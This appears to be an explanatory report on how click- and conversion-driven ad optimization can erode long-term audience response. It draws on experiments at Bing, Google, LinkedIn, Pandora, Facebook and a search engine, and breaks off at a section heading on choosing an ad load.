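# When optimizing for clicks and sales weakens long-term response

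## What click and conversion tests measure and what they miss

Online advertisers, shops, search engines and news sites often use software called an optimizer, which chooses or writes messages according to the clicks, purchases or approval they produce. It tries several versions of an ad, a headline or a page, counts the clicks or purchases that follow, and shows the more successful version more often. This method is good at finding what people respond to this week but worse at predicting what they will do next year, because people learn from the messages they see. Someone who has clicked on enough disappointing ads may stop looking at ads, and someone who gets too many notifications may turn them off. A change that looked like an improvement can then leave the sender with less response than before.

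Google's advertising system has a simple version of this loop. An advertiser with several ads for one product can choose a setting named "Optimize". As results accumulate, according to Google's help page *Use ad rotation*, the system gives more showings to the ads predicted to attract more clicks. With automated bidding, it also favors ads likely to bring conversions, which are the actions the sender wants, such as purchases, sign-ups or donations. The usual measure of clicks is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the message appeared. Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* gives the example of 5 clicks on 100 showings, which is a CTR of 5%. An advertiser cannot tell from the rate alone why people clicked or whether they were glad they did, though Google also considers the page behind the ad when it ranks ads.

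Google records a purchase as a conversion only if it happens within a set window after the ad click. Google's *About conversion windows* gives a default of 30 days, which advertisers can change to anything from 1 to 90 days, depending on the data source. Automated bidding optimizes for the window the advertiser picks. If a customer buys on the third day, regrets it and ignores the company's ads from then on, Google still counts one conversion.

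To compare two versions fairly, companies run an A/B test. They randomly assign people to the existing version (the control) or the changed one (the treatment), keep each person in the same group throughout, and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who behave differently usually differ in other ways too. *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on such tests, gives the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less, not because crashes make customers stay.

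### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

A sound A/B test can still mislead if the company looks at the wrong number. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. That group made over 10% more distinct queries per user, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. Bing's executives wanted both to rise, since their main long-term goals included Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search. Queries rose because people whose first search failed had to search again. Revenue rose because people clicked more on the ads, which looked more useful next to bad results.

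The Microsoft researchers pointed out that, on those figures, Bing should have made its results worse on purpose. They compared the gain to what a shop earns when it raises its prices, takes more money for a while and then loses customers to its competitors. This comparison is an argument, since they gave no long-run figures for this bug. They did report that after a bug had given users "a really bad experience", those users' behavior had not fully recovered three months later.

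Their analysis splits the number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session here is a stretch of searching that ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. An A/B test cannot measure an effect on users per month, because the experimenter decides how many people go into each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, because a rise may mean people are struggling and a fall may mean they have given up. The researchers therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion, reasoning that satisfied people come back.

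A company's overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is the measure it uses to decide whether a change has succeeded. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu, a test must be able to measure the OEC within a week or two, and the company must have reason to believe that the OEC drives its long-term goal. Revenue alone doesn't meet the second requirement, since a company can raise it for a while by covering the page with ads. Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience.

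But a rise in revenue is not a bad sign in itself. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by joining them to the line of text below. More than six months passed before a developer tried it, and within hours the change set off an alarm for suspiciously high revenue. The increase was real. Revenue rose 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, with no significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Microsoft repeated the test several times over a long period. So Bing had one large gain that came from frustrating its users and another that apparently did them little harm, and it could not tell the two apart from revenue alone. Judging any optimizer therefore requires checking whether its gains today reduce response later.

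### What happened when the search results stayed bad

The bug experiment did not show what users do when poor results persist. Song, Shi and Fu (2013) reported a deliberate test of this question in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*. For 47 days between January and March 2011, a large search engine gave half of 2.2 million users results from an older and worse ranking program. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) identify the engine as Bing in *Evaluating for the Long Term*. The top ten results changed for nearly every query, but the first three or five stayed the same for many.

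For the first three days, people given worse search results had more sessions per user. Then the count began to fall, but the shortfall became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. An experimenter who stopped on the third day could have concluded that people liked the worse program. Yet on the first day, people already needed over 2% more distinct queries per session, and fewer of their searches succeeded, meaning that they led to a click followed by a stay of more than 30 seconds.

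The damage over the whole experiment was small. People who got the worse results were active on 4.500 days on average, about 0.3% fewer than the 4.515 in the control group. The span between a person's first and last active day was the same in both groups, around 11 days, so there was no sign that more people had quit.

Those averages include many people who rarely saw a bad result. Song and colleagues therefore identified about 450 queries for which human raters had judged the top three results much worse. They selected about 5,100 people in the treatment group who first made one of these queries after the third week, and a similar number from the control group. Among the affected users, sessions per user fell by 5% in the first few days and by as much as 20% at the worst point. This shows that the overall average understates the effect on people who got much worse results. However, the 20%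 figure is a daily peak in a small group that the researchers selected afterwards, so it does not represent the effect of the experiment as a whole.

The same people's CTR, which here means the share of queries that got at least one click, dropped in the first week and then returned to about the control group's level, even though they continued to visit less. Meanwhile, the share of their queries that merely looked for a known site, such as Facebook or Amazon, rose from about 40% to 64% on day 40. Even a poor search engine answers such queries well. An analyst who watched only CTR would have thought the problem had gone away.

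Clicks were still informative when the researchers combined them with other measurements. They trained a program to predict whether a regular user would visit more or less often in the fourth week than in the third. The program did about as well as random guessing when it used only the number of past sessions. With 60 measurements, including clicks, searches without clicks and session length, it was right 72% of the time.

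### Four different losses

"Fatigue" is a common word for all of this, but it covers four losses that call for different measurements.

An audience may stay but respond less to the same channel. Readers may still open the page but learn not to notice the ads on it, which Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, call ad blindness. An audience may also leave, either all at once or by coming less and less often, as the affected Bing users did. Whether people keep choosing to come back is usually called retention. People may also keep responding while they grow less satisfied, perhaps because they have no good alternative. Finally, a message's effect on belief may fade. An ad may persuade someone that a brand is reliable, but a few months later the person no longer believes it, despite being as willing as ever to read the next ad. Neither Bing experiment measured beliefs.

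| Measurement | Loss it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CTR | Weaker response, if the company later shows the same messages to groups with different past exposure | Leaves out people who have gone |
| Conversion | Weaker response, under the same condition | Ends with the conversion window |
| Engagement: any recorded action, such as a click, a comment or a minute watched | Weaker response or departure, when it falls | Can rise because people are struggling |
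| Sessions per user, active days | Departure, including gradual departure | Moves slowly; misses ad blindness in those who stay |
| Retention | Departure | Slower still |
| Search success, satisfaction surveys | Dissatisfaction | Does not show whether people will act on it |
| The same question about a belief, asked again months later | Fading belief | Needs a comparison group that never saw the message |

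Click-through rate (CTR) can rise while an audience shrinks. Suppose 1,000 people each see one message a day and 100 click, for a CTR of 10%. If 300 people who never click become annoyed and leave, and 20 of the clickers stop clicking but stay, daily clicks fall by a fifth to 80, but CTR rises to 11.4% because only 700 people remain.

*Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search* (2026) tested two ways of arranging a page of search results. One based each region's weight on its CTR, and the other based it on a measure of satisfaction with the whole page. Both raised search CTR by 0.02%, but long-term revenue fell by 0.001% with the click-based weights and rose by 0.005% with the satisfaction-based weights. The differences are tiny, though statistically significant. The test lasted one month, so the long-term figure is presumably a projection.

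Engagement is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the service. At Bing, longer sessions were a symptom of failed searches. On the browsing service in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), the typical gap before the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes. Session lengths were not randomly assigned, so people with more free time may both browse longer and return sooner. Even on this service, heavy shallow browsing was often a misleading sign of who would stay, once the analysis accounted for how much people had seen.

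### Why companies do not wait for the answer

The short-run effect is the difference between two versions during a normal test, usually days or weeks. The long-run effect is the difference after people have had months or years to change their behavior. To measure it directly, every test would have to run until it appears. Sigerson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, say tests normally run from three days to three months. A social network may need less than a week, while a travel site has to wait longer for people to book. They also report that, in a survey of the thirteen organizations behind *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019), most tests lasted two weeks or less.

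Companies judge their business by quarterly or annual results, and the workshop's participants all agreed that ordinary tests cannot run long enough to observe them. One reason is that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Another is that habits change slowly. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the gap between the current and eventual effect shrinks by the same proportion each week, a one-week test measures about 15% of the eventual effect and a two-week test about 28%.

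Running a test longer does not always make it more precise. For sessions per user, the measure that Bing relied on, Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error hardly shrank over a month, because the differences between users grew as the test went on. They recommend putting more people into the test each day.

Long tests also have faults, and Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) describe several in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*. Many sites recognize a visitor by a cookie, a small file in the browser. A person who deletes it looks like a new user and may be assigned to the other group. If the people who most dislike a change leave, the results from those who remain make the change look better than it is. Sigerson and colleagues note a related bias in short tests, which include too many heavy users and miss anyone who does not visit while the test is running.

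Some companies keep a holdout, a random group that goes without a change for months or years, to measure the change's lasting effect. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Holdouts are expensive because engineers have to maintain the old version, and the people in them miss any improvement the new one brings. For most decisions, companies extrapolate from the short test, and most of the workshop's participants thought this usually gets the direction of the effect right, though not necessarily its size.

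## Measuring whether people have learned to ignore ads

Researchers first reported "banner blindness" in the late 1990s, when they noticed that website visitors actively ignored banner ads. The eye-tracking study *Text Advertising Blindness* tested for the same habit with text-only ads. People missed information in text ads on the right side of the page more often than in those at the top.

The large fall in banner click rates since the 1990s is weak evidence that people learned to ignore ads, because so much else about the web changed over the same years. The early web had a smaller and more curious audience. Pages also came to carry more ads, which lowers the click rate by itself. Someone who clicks one banner a week has a click rate of 2% if they see 50 banners that week and 0.2% if they see 500, even if they are just as interested in ads. Eye tracking measures attention more directly,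 but people may miss the right side of a page because of how they read, not because past ads disappointed them. To show learning, an experimenter needs two groups of similar people who see the same ads on the same day and differ only in the ads they saw before.

### Why a longer A/B test is not enough

Running an ordinary A/B test for several months was not enough to measure whether people had learned to ignore Google's search ads, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. After three months, the difference between the two groups mixes a primary effect with a learned effect. The primary effect is what the change does to anyone who sees it today, whatever they saw before. The learned effect comes from earlier exposure to the change.

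An invented example shows the difference. A search engine starts to show one group more ads per page. Control users, who still see the normal number, click an ad on 10.0% of their searches. (This rate counts clicks per search, not per ad, so extra ads can raise it.) After 90 days of heavier ads, the exposed group clicks on 11.4% of searches, and the A/B test shows a gain of 14%. But people who see the heavier ads for the first time that day click on 12.0%. The primary effect is therefore +20%, and the learned effect is -5%, because 11.4 is 95% of 12.0:

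1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14

The A/B test gives only the combined effect, 1.14. The fall in the gain from 20% on the first day to 14% on the last is not a reliable measure of the learned effect, because the primary effect also changes over time. Suppose the 90th day falls just before Christmas, when shoppers take more interest in the extra ads, and newcomers click on 12.6% of searches instead of 12.0%. With the same learned loss of 5%, the exposed group clicks on 11.97%. If control users still click on 10.0%, the test shows a gain of about 20%, as it did on the first day, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that users haven't learned to ignore the ads.

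According to Hohnhold and colleagues, learned effects are often much smaller than primary effects, so a change of season or an unrelated software update can hide them. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for this with statistical models, because too many things could shift the primary effect and they could not easily predict which would interact with the change they were testing. Even a successful model might not have been credible enough to support a major business decision. They solved the problem by changing the experiment.

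### Two ways to isolate the learned effect

An A/A test gives both groups identical treatment, and companies normally use it to look for faults in their experiment software. Google's researchers run one before the A/B test and another after it. In the first, the pre-period, they check that the two groups behave alike. Then one group gets the heavier ads for several months. In the second, the post-period, both groups see the normal ads again. The primary effect is now gone and the season affects both groups equally, so any remaining difference must come from what the exposed group saw earlier.

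In the example, the exposed group now clicks on 9.5% of searches and the control group on 10.0%, which again gives a learned effect of -5%.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Control group | Exposed group | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-period: normal ads for all | 10.0% | 10.0% | not used |
| Day 90 of the test | 10.0%, normal ads | 11.4%, heavier ads | 12.0%, heavier ads |
| Post-period: normal ads for all | 10.0% | 9.5% | not used |

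Hohnhold and colleagues found that post-periods gave reliable and repeatable results for a wide variety of changes to search ads. But the company learns nothing until the treatment ends. It also has to take the measurement soon afterwards, since people can presumably unlearn a habit too.

To measure learning while it happens, Google also shows the heavier ads to a second group, the newcomers in the table. It selects this group afresh each day from a large pool of users. People in the pool see normal ads on nearly all other days, so they have the same habits as control users. Each day, Google compares the newcomers with the exposed group, which also sees the heavier ads that day but has a long history of seeing them. Google identifies users by cookies and calls this design "cookie cookie-day".

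The two methods agree in the example because it assumes people become 5% less likely to click each ad they see. Real habits may be more specific. If people learn to skip only the extra ads at the bottom of the page, the daily comparison will pick this up, but the post-period measurement may not, because those ads are no longer shown.

A learned loss doesn't necessarily make the change a mistake. In the example, the exposed group has become less willing to click but still clicks 14% more than the control group. The heavier ads would produce fewer clicks than the normal ones only if the learned loss exceeded 16.7%. But if the primary effect were only +3%, a learned loss of 3% would cancel it. So ad blindness is most likely to turn a short-run gain into a long-run loss when the short-run gain is small.

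### How quickly the habit forms

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to Google's ad load (the number of ads it shows) and to its ranking of ads. In each case, users' average willingness to click moved toward a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve described this reasonably well:

U(t) = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here U(t) is the learned effect after t days, and L is the limit it would approach if the treatment never ended. A negative L means ad blindness, and a positive L means ad sightedness, where people click more readily because the ads they saw before were good. The rate k determines how fast the effect approaches L. It reaches half of L after 0.693/k days and three quarters after twice that time.

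The same rate fitted all ten changes, although their limits differed. A company that already knows the rate can therefore estimate the limit from an early measurement. Suppose that half of the effect arrives in 30 days, so k is about 0.023. By day 90 the effect is 87.5% complete, and the -5% in the example implies a limit of about -5.7%. On day 14 only 28% of the effect has arrived, and the learned loss is 1.6%. An analyst estimating the limit from that figure has to multiply both the figure and its margin of error by about 3.6.

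The estimate also depends on the assumed rate of learning. If half of the effect takes 60 days to arrive, the same -5% on day 90 implies a limit of -7.7%. There are signs that learning can be this slow. Sigerson and colleagues cite Google's finding that the learned effects of mobile ad load kept growing after many weeks, and the music service Pandora's finding that the effects of ad load after a year could be more than double those at two months. On an exponential curve, the Pandora finding is possible only if half of the effect takes about two months or longer to arrive.

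The curve averages over a population, so a 5% loss could mean that everyone clicks slightly less often or that a few people have stopped clicking ads altogether.

### What Google found and changed

The learned effects depended on the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked before. Hohnhold and O'Brien measured quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of its landing page, the page that opens when someone clicks. This explains how optimizing for clicks can make people less responsive to ads. An ad that oversells its landing page can win many clicks today, but it also teaches people that clicking on ads is a waste of time. Much of the resulting loss falls on other advertisers, whose ads the same people see later, so the advertiser responsible has little reason to stop. Google has a strong reason to intervene because it sells all the ads.

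In 2011 Google changed the function that ranks ads in its auction so that it took account of the long-term effect of showing each ad. The new function gave more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. Google (2023) describes a score of this kind in internal slides that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against the company:

long-term value = bid × predicted CTR − blindness cost

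Suppose one advertiser bids $2.00 per click and another bids $1.60, and Google predicts a CTR of 5% for both ads. A thousand showings are then worth $100 from the first advertiser and $80 from the second. If the first ad has a poor landing page and a blindness cost of $40, while the second has a cost of $10, their scores are $60 and $70. The second ad ranks higher although it brings in less money today. (The dollar amounts are invented.)

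Google also reduced its mobile ad load by about 50% over two years, after long studies found strong learned effects on smartphones. Hohnhold and colleagues describe the results as good for both users and the business. This is Google's assessment of its own decision, but halving the ad load based on a measurement is a costly step, which suggests that Google trusted the method.

According to the internal slides, Google also cut ad load dramatically with a set of auction changes called Melting Pot, which raised its reserves, the thresholds an ad must meet to appear. Revenue per thousand searches fell sharply at first, and a two-week test would have led Google to reject the changes. But revenue per thousand searches recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months.

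It is less clear how much of the recovery came from users. According to the slides, reserves also act as a pricing mechanism, because a higher reserve raises what advertisers pay. Advertisers may also have raised their bids to win back lost places, which would have increased revenue even if users had learned nothing. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that experiments that randomize users are not suited to capturing how advertisers react. Outsiders can't easily check either explanation, since Google does not tell advertisers how it calculates Ad Rank, its score for ordering ads. The US Department of Justice (2023) complained about this in its trial slides, which describe Ad Rank as an ad's long-term value to Google.

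At the trial, a Google witness cited the 2015 paper to explain why the company does not show more ads. In the transcript published by The Capitol Forum (2023), the witness agreed that more ads would raise revenue in the very short term but said that they make "users go away". This claim goes further than the paper's main measurement, people's willingness to click. Melting Pot offers more direct evidence on whether people come back. Its slides report a small effect, with users learning to make about 0.4% more searches, and describe this as only the latest result.

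### Where the measurement goes wrong

Google's method depends on knowing which ads each person has seen, and cookies record this unreliably. When people in the exposed group delete their cookies, Google may later count them among the newcomers. Someone who searches on a phone and a laptop has two cookies and can end up in both groups. Both problems make the groups more alike, so the learned effect looks smaller than it is. An analyst can restrict the comparison to cookies that lasted the whole 90 days, but people who keep their cookies may differ from people who delete them. This creates the selection bias that Dmitriev and colleagues warn about.

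The problem is large because a few people delete cookies constantly. ClickZ's *Cookie Deletion and Upper-Funnel Targeting* cites a 2007 study by the measurement company comScore in which 7% of browsers accounted for 35% of cookies over 30 days. These browsers averaged about seven times as many cookies as the others. The article also reports that the cookies of the lightest users disappeared about twice as fast as those of heavy users. Part of this difference may be circular, since a cookie deleted after one visit looks like a light user's. Still, a study that relies on long-lived cookies probably includes too many heavy users, and so does the daily group of newcomers, as in other short tests.

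Hohnhold and colleagues considered whether a fault in the cookies could fully explain their learned effects. They thought it unlikely because ad quality reliably predicted the effects, and there is no obvious reason why it should predict a cookie fault. They also ran negative controls, which are comparisons where no effect should appear, and checked that the effects varied sensibly with the size of the treatment. These checks are good evidence that the learning was real, but weaker evidence about whether people who rarely search, or who often delete their cookies, learn as much or as fast.

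Personalization also distorts the daily comparison, which requires the exposed group and the newcomers to see the same ads. A system that chooses ads by each person's past clicks will show the two groups different ads. After three months of heavier ads, the system may have more clicks from the exposed group to learn from. That group then gets better-chosen ads than the newcomers and clicks on more of them, which hides some of its blindness. A company can avoid this by switching off personalization during the measurement, although the ads will then suit people less well.

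The last difficulty is that long studies are scarce. Google wanted a model that would predict learned effects from short-run measurements, so it would not need a long study for every change. But each long study usually takes about three months and gives the model one data point. By comparison, Google runs roughly a thousand experiments a year on search ad quality, according to testimony by Google's Jerry Dischler quoted by the Department of Justice.

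With so little data, a model can fit the past studies well and still fail on the next one. The standard safeguard is to leave some studies out when fitting the model, then test whether it can predict them. This test can still make a model look better than it is, because several of Google's studies tested similar changes, so a study that was left out may closely resemble one used to fit the model. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore recommend keeping similar studies together when dividing the data, and choosing models that people can interpret. Their models predicted reactions to a fairly large class of changes to the ads system, but reactions to changes in the page's appearance were much harder to predict. According to Google's slides, prediction works for small variations in the short-run measurements. A company that redesigns its ads completely would need a new long study.

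### LinkedIn's test with logged-in members

LinkedIn could avoid the problem of deleted cookies because its members log in. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used Google's daily comparison to study ads placed among posts from a member's network in the mobile app's feed. They varied the minimum gap between ads from 3 to 9; it was normally 6. For each gap tested, about a million members kept that gap for roughly three months. Another group of about 50 million had the test gap on 0.42% of occasions and the normal gap otherwise. The researchers compared how the two groups responded to the test gap.

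They divide revenue into four factors:

revenue = sessions × ads shown per session × clicks per ad shown × price per click

A smaller gap between ads immediately raises the number of ads per session, but it can lower each of the other factors later. Members who learn to ignore ads click less, and members who get annoyed visit less. If the ads become less effective, advertisers may leave and the price per click may fall.

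More ads raised revenue, but CTR and members' activity in the feed fell. As members gained experience, they also became less willing to click with the gap at 3 (ad blindness) and more willing with the gap at 9 (ad sightedness). These learned effects on CTR and revenue were statistically significant but much smaller than the immediate ones. (In the paper, "long-term impact" means the learned part alone.) The extra ads had therefore not become a net loss within three months, though the learned effect on revenue was trending strongly downward and most of the learned effects were still growing when the researchers reported their results.

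LinkedIn's result is consistent with Google's, since Google's researchers also found that learned effects are usually much smaller than primary ones. Google had also found that ad quality drives learning, and the LinkedIn test held quality constant and varied only the spacing between ads, so it may well have found less learning for that reason. The test may also understate learning because the members in it still saw the normal number of ads on the desktop and mobile websites.

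The initial effect on CTR was two to three times as large among people who used LinkedIn daily as among those who had not visited in the past month. It then stayed flat for daily users, while the effect among inactive members gradually caught up. Yan and colleagues conclude that active members learn fast and settle early. This would make Google's cookie problem more serious, since a sample with too many heavy users would make learning look faster than it is for everyone else. However, daily users also had a larger percentage change in the number of ads they saw, because LinkedIn had more ads available to target at them. Some of their larger initial response may reflect this difference instead of faster learning.

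Total activity in the feed fell when ads were closer together but did not change further over the three months. The number of different members who interacted with the feed kept changing. Very active members account for most of the total activity, so the total can stay steady while less active members gradually stop taking part.

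## Finding how many ads an audience will tolerate

The Google and LinkedIn studies mainly measured whether people who had seen more ads became less willing to click. A service that earns money from ads also needs to know how many people will use it less, or leave, if it shows more ads. Pandora, an internet radio service that interrupts its music with audio ads, ran the most thorough test of this. As Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Pandora varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Each listener stayed at the same ad level throughout, for up to 21 months.

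### Twenty-one months of extra ads on Pandora

Pandora normally had four ad breaks an hour, which alternated between one ad and two. In the experiment, it scheduled three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each. Pandora randomly assigned 1% of its listeners to each of the nine combinations. Another 10% formed a control group with the normal schedule.

The schedules ranged from 3 to 12 ads an hour, but listeners heard between 2.7 and 5.0. Pandora often had no suitable ad to play, because advertisers book particular audiences and limit how often one person hears the same ad. The experiment also changed the schedule only in the mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening. The number of ads a person heard therefore depended partly on who they were and how they listened. To remove this influence, the researchers compared whole groups, relating each group's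 average number of ads to its average listening.

In the final month, the group with the fewest ads listened 1.8% more than the control group, and the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less. All the groups fell close to a straight line:

listening hours = 107.6 − 2.082 × ads per hour

Here 100 stands for the control group's average. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1% and the number of days people listened by 1.9%.

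Most of the lost listening came from people who used Pandora less often or stopped altogether. For each extra ad per hour, the share of people who listened at all in the final month fell by 0.92%. Those who still listened did so on 0.95% fewer days, but their hours per active day fell by only 0.40%. Goli and colleagues suggest that outside circumstances, such as the length of a commute, often determine how long a session lasts. A company that tracked only session length would have missed over 80% of the loss.

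How the ads were grouped into breaks mattered little. An extra break with two ads reduced listening hours by 4.1%, about twice the 2.0% reduction from an extra break with one ad. There was weak evidence that people preferred shorter, more frequent breaks.

The effect of additional ads on listening grew for 12 to 15 months before mostly leveling off. A 1% increase in the number of ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and about 0.07% by the end. A one-month test would have detected the loss but measured only about a third of its eventual size.

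Even after 21 months, playing more ads per hour did not reduce the total number of ads Pandora could deliver. The group with the most ads heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest but listened about 4.5% less, so it heard roughly 75% more in total. The published results don't show whether Pandora made more money, because the researchers' agreement with the company did not allow them to publish a comparison of costs and benefits.

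Some listeners avoided the ads by paying for Pandora's ad-free subscription, which cost $4.99 a month. Each extra ad per hour raised the share of subscribers at the end of the experiment by 0.14 percentage points and the share of people who had stopped listening by 0.34 points, so more than two people left for every additional subscriber. This ratio varied with age. Among listeners aged 18 to 24, the increases were 0.09 points for subscribing and 0.33 for leaving. Among those over 55, they were almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.22. The researchers doubt that age itself is the cause and point to differences in income and in familiarity with other services.

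### Why Pandora's ordinary records were misleading

An experiment of this length is expensive, so Goli and colleagues checked whether Pandora could have learned the same things from its existing records. Among the 18 million people in the control group, they compared those who happened to hear more ads with those who heard fewer.

The simplest comparison suggested that each extra ad per hour reduced listening by 3.5%, while the experiment found 2.1%. When the researchers adjusted for age, zip code and earlier listening, which should have made the comparison fairer, the estimate rose to 6.3%. A third method, which relied on advertisers wanting different age groups in different cities, gave 11.5%. Following the same people over time also overstated the loss by a factor of about three.

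One likely reason is that how much people listen also affects how many ads they hear. Limits on repeating ads mean that someone who plays Pandora all day can use up the ads aimed at them and then hear fewer per hour. Heavy listeners would therefore tend to have a lower ad load even if ads had no effect on how much people listen.

Two of the effects estimated from the records were in the wrong direction. Breaks with two ads seemed to make people listen more, probably because the people advertisers most want to reach get more of these breaks and also listen longer. The experiment showed that extra ads increased subscriptions, but in the records they seemed to reduce them. The limits on repetition may explain this error too, if heavy listeners are the most likely to subscribe and also hear fewer ads per hour.

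### Facebook users who never saw ads

Ads do not always make people value a service less. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a randomly chosen group of users who see no ads in their newsfeed. In 2022, the group made up 0.5% of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) asked users with and without ads how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month.

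The survey ran in 13 countries in spring 2022. Each person received one offer of between $5 and $100 to stay off Facebook for a month, and could only accept or refuse it. People knew that some of the offers would be real, and Meta, Facebook's owner, paid 113 users who stayed off for the month. The researchers could analyze 53,083 of the 53,166 responses. They estimated that half of the users without ads would refuse $31.95, and half of those with ads would refuse $31.04.

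The difference of 91 cents is not distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $3.06 a month for people with ads to a gain of $1.25. That estimate is precise relative to the value people put on Facebook, but not relative to Facebook's revenue, which was then $3.18 per user per month worldwide and $16.10 in the United States and Canada. The typical user's loss from ads could therefore be almost as large as Facebook's worldwide revenue per user.

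People with ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, a statistically significant difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell why. Ads may send people to other websites, as advertisers intend, or replace posts that would have held their attention longer. Facebook loses their time in both cases, but neither explanation would mean that people resent the ads.

Four of the seven authors worked for Meta and had a financial interest in it, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The survey could also reach only people who still used Facebook, so it would have missed anyone ads had driven away. The researchers looked for signs of this and found that people with ads had, if anything, slightly older accounts. If ads had driven many people away, those accounts would have been newer. The typical account in both groups was more than 11 years old.

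A larger limitation for choosing an ad load is that Facebook compared its normal number of ads with almost none. No group saw an intermediate or much higher number, so a company cannot learn from this comparison whether it can safely add one more ad. In the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers therefore warn against applying the result to every level of advertising.

### A search engine that people used more with prominent ads

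In one experiment, people even used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, studied 3.3 million US users of a large search engine over two months. Half saw the normal page. For the other half, the search engine moved some ads from the main column to the side, where few people click. People with the normal page saw 20.5% more ads in the main column but only 1% more ads in total, so the experiment tested the prominence of ads more than their number.

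People shown more prominent ads made 2.47% more searches. Bing's bug showed that searches can rise because people are struggling, and Sahni and Zhang tested this explanation in several ways. Search sessions also rose. The increase continued after the experiment ended, when both groups saw the same kind of page, so a worse layout could no longer be forcing people to search again. It was also larger among people who had previously searched for a rival search engine, who could presumably switch most easily. The researchers infer from this behavior that people preferred the page with prominent ads, but they did not ask anyone how satisfied they were.

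Their explanation is that ads supply information the unpaid results lack. Search engines rank a website partly by how many other sites link to it, which puts new sites at a disadvantage. A new business can buy an ad instead of waiting for links. The newest tenth of websites received 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent. The effect on searches was also larger when the unpaid results for a query had previously attracted few clicks.

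The result mostly concerns occasional users. The median person made two searches in two months, and only about 3% had used the search engine in the six weeks before the experiment. After Google's Melting Pot changes, people saw fewer ads and searched slightly more, which points in the other direction. Interviewed for *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads. (You Might Be Surprised.)* (Kinni, 2024), Sahni accepted that not all search ads are good and claimed only that they can benefit users on the whole.

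### What an annoying ad costs

Ad quality can matter more than whether there are any ads. For *The Cost of Annoying Ads*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri had people rate real display ads and picked the ten most and ten least annoying. They then hired 1,223 online workers to sort emails into categories. Each email appeared beside two annoying ads, two inoffensive ads or blank space, and workers could stop whenever they liked.

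People who saw inoffensive ads viewed 19% more emails than people who saw annoying ads, and people who saw no ads viewed 25% more than the annoying-ads group. The difference between inoffensive ads and no ads was not statistically significant.

The researchers also varied the pay, which allowed them to put a price on the annoyance. A raise of 0.2 cents per email led people to view about 16.58 more emails each. Removing the annoying ads led them to view 12.68 more. Removing the ads therefore had the same effect as a raise of

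0.2 × 12.68 / 16.58 = 0.153 cents per email

Removing the annoying ads was worth $1.53 per thousand views, and replacing them with inoffensive ones was worth $1.15. A website that earns less than $1.53 per thousand views from an annoying ad could be better off without it. According to Microsoft's *The Dollar Cost of Annoying Display Ads*, Goldstein said that running the bad ads at market rates during the experiment would have lost money compared with showing none.

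These workers could easily move to another task. Goldstein and colleagues therefore expect the figures to apply better to sites that are easy to leave, such as news sites, than to email services, where switching is a nuisance. The experiment also measured how soon people quit a single job, not whether they would come back months later.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What changed | Result |
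|---|---|---|
| Goli and colleagues, Pandora | Number of audio ads per hour | 2.1% less listening per extra ad |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Facebook | Normal ads or almost none | No clear difference in value; 9.4% less time with ads |
| Sahni and Zhang, search engine | Prominence of search ads | 2.47% more searches with prominent ads |
| Goldstein and colleagues, paid email task | Annoying, inoffensive or no ads | Only annoying ads clearly made people stop sooner |

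The Pandora and Facebook results are closer than they seem. If Pandora's straight line continued down to zero ads, listening would be at a level of 107.6, which would mean that the normal ad load reduces listening by about 7%. That is close to the 9.4% drop in time spent on Facebook, although the estimate is rough because no Pandora group heard fewer than 2.7 ads an hour. The results seem to conflict mainly because the Facebook researchers also studied how much people valued the service. People can use a service less without resenting its ads. Sahni and Zhang give the example of a Pandora listener who hears an ad for a freelance job site, finds work and has less time for music.

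The search result is a real exception, since use went up. Someone looking for a plumber may be glad to see a plumber's ad, and can easily skip it if not. A Pandora listener has to sit through an ad that probably has nothing to do with the music. Search engines also put only ads above a certain score in the main column, so even the extra ads were fairly good. Any of these differences could explain why the ads did no harm, and none of the four studies varied them separately. A manager should therefore be wary of applying results from a different kind of service.

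### Choosing an ad load from short-run and long-run estimates

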